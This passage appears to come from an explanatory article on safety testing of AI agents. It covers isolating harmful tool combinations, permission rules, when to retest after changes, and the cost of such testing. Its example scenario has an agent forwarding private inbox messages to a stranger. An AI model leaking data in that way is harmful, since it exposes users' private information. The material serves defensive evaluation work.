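The same idea works with permission rules, which software can enforce regardless of what the model does. Suppose an agent with access to the inbox, the vendor file, outgoing email and the payment tool forwards private messages to a stranger. The evaluator removes one tool at a time and repeats the test. Removing the vendor file or the payment tool doesn't stop the leak, but removing the inbox or outgoing email does. Those two tools are a minimal toxic combination, so the company can add them to its rule set. A rule that uses labels,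 such as private data and outbound channels, would also cover a chat tool the company buys later. The evaluator should keep the original case as a test in case someone weakens the rule.

### When to test again

OpenAI recommends a new review when an agent gains tools, access to data, autonomy or a different environment to run in. A change of model belongs on the list too, as the SCR-Bench results showed. Some changes require much less retesting than others:

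| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| A new tool, or a new action in an existing tool | Combinations that include it |
| Access to new data | Combinations that include a tool that can read the data |
| Removal of an approval step | Every harmful outcome that the step could have stopped |
| A new environment | Tools that depend on its network, files or passwords |
| A new model | Everything |

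Adding a tool can require few or no extra configurations. With an eleventh tool, the minimum number rises from six to seven for pairs, and stays at 12 for groups of three and 24 for groups of four. Results for the older combinations are still useful if nothing else has changed, although the new tool could affect how the agent uses the older ones.

A new model requires the most testing because all the earlier results came from the old one. The company could first test the combinations that previously caused harm and stop if the new model fails. If it passes, the company still has to test the rest, since the new model may have weaknesses that the old one didn't.

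### The cost, and why single-tool tests are still useful

Lia and Roy Dipta ran 202,290 tests. One pass through the full set took 3,678 tests per model, and 13 of the 16 models went through it four times. They also built and checked the combined hazards for every scenario by hand. A company would first have to create its own simulated inbox, vendor file and payment system, because repeated tests on real systems could send money to a thief. Someone would then have to investigate the failures, which may take longer than running the tests.

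Single-tool tests save some of this work. If a payment tool accepts negative amounts, a test of that tool will find the fault in minutes. In a test with ten tools, somebody would first have to work out where the problem came from. NIST's evidence that many software failures involve only one or two factors is another reason to start small. OpenAI also advises companies to model threats to separate components first, because this is easier than starting with the whole system.

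Tests of each tool alone provide two of the four figures needed to calculate the interaction between a pair of tools. Without them, an evaluator who sees harm when an agent has both tools can't tell whether the combination caused it. A tool that is dangerous by itself, such as an unrestricted shell, should fail these individual tests before anyone spends money testing it with other tools.
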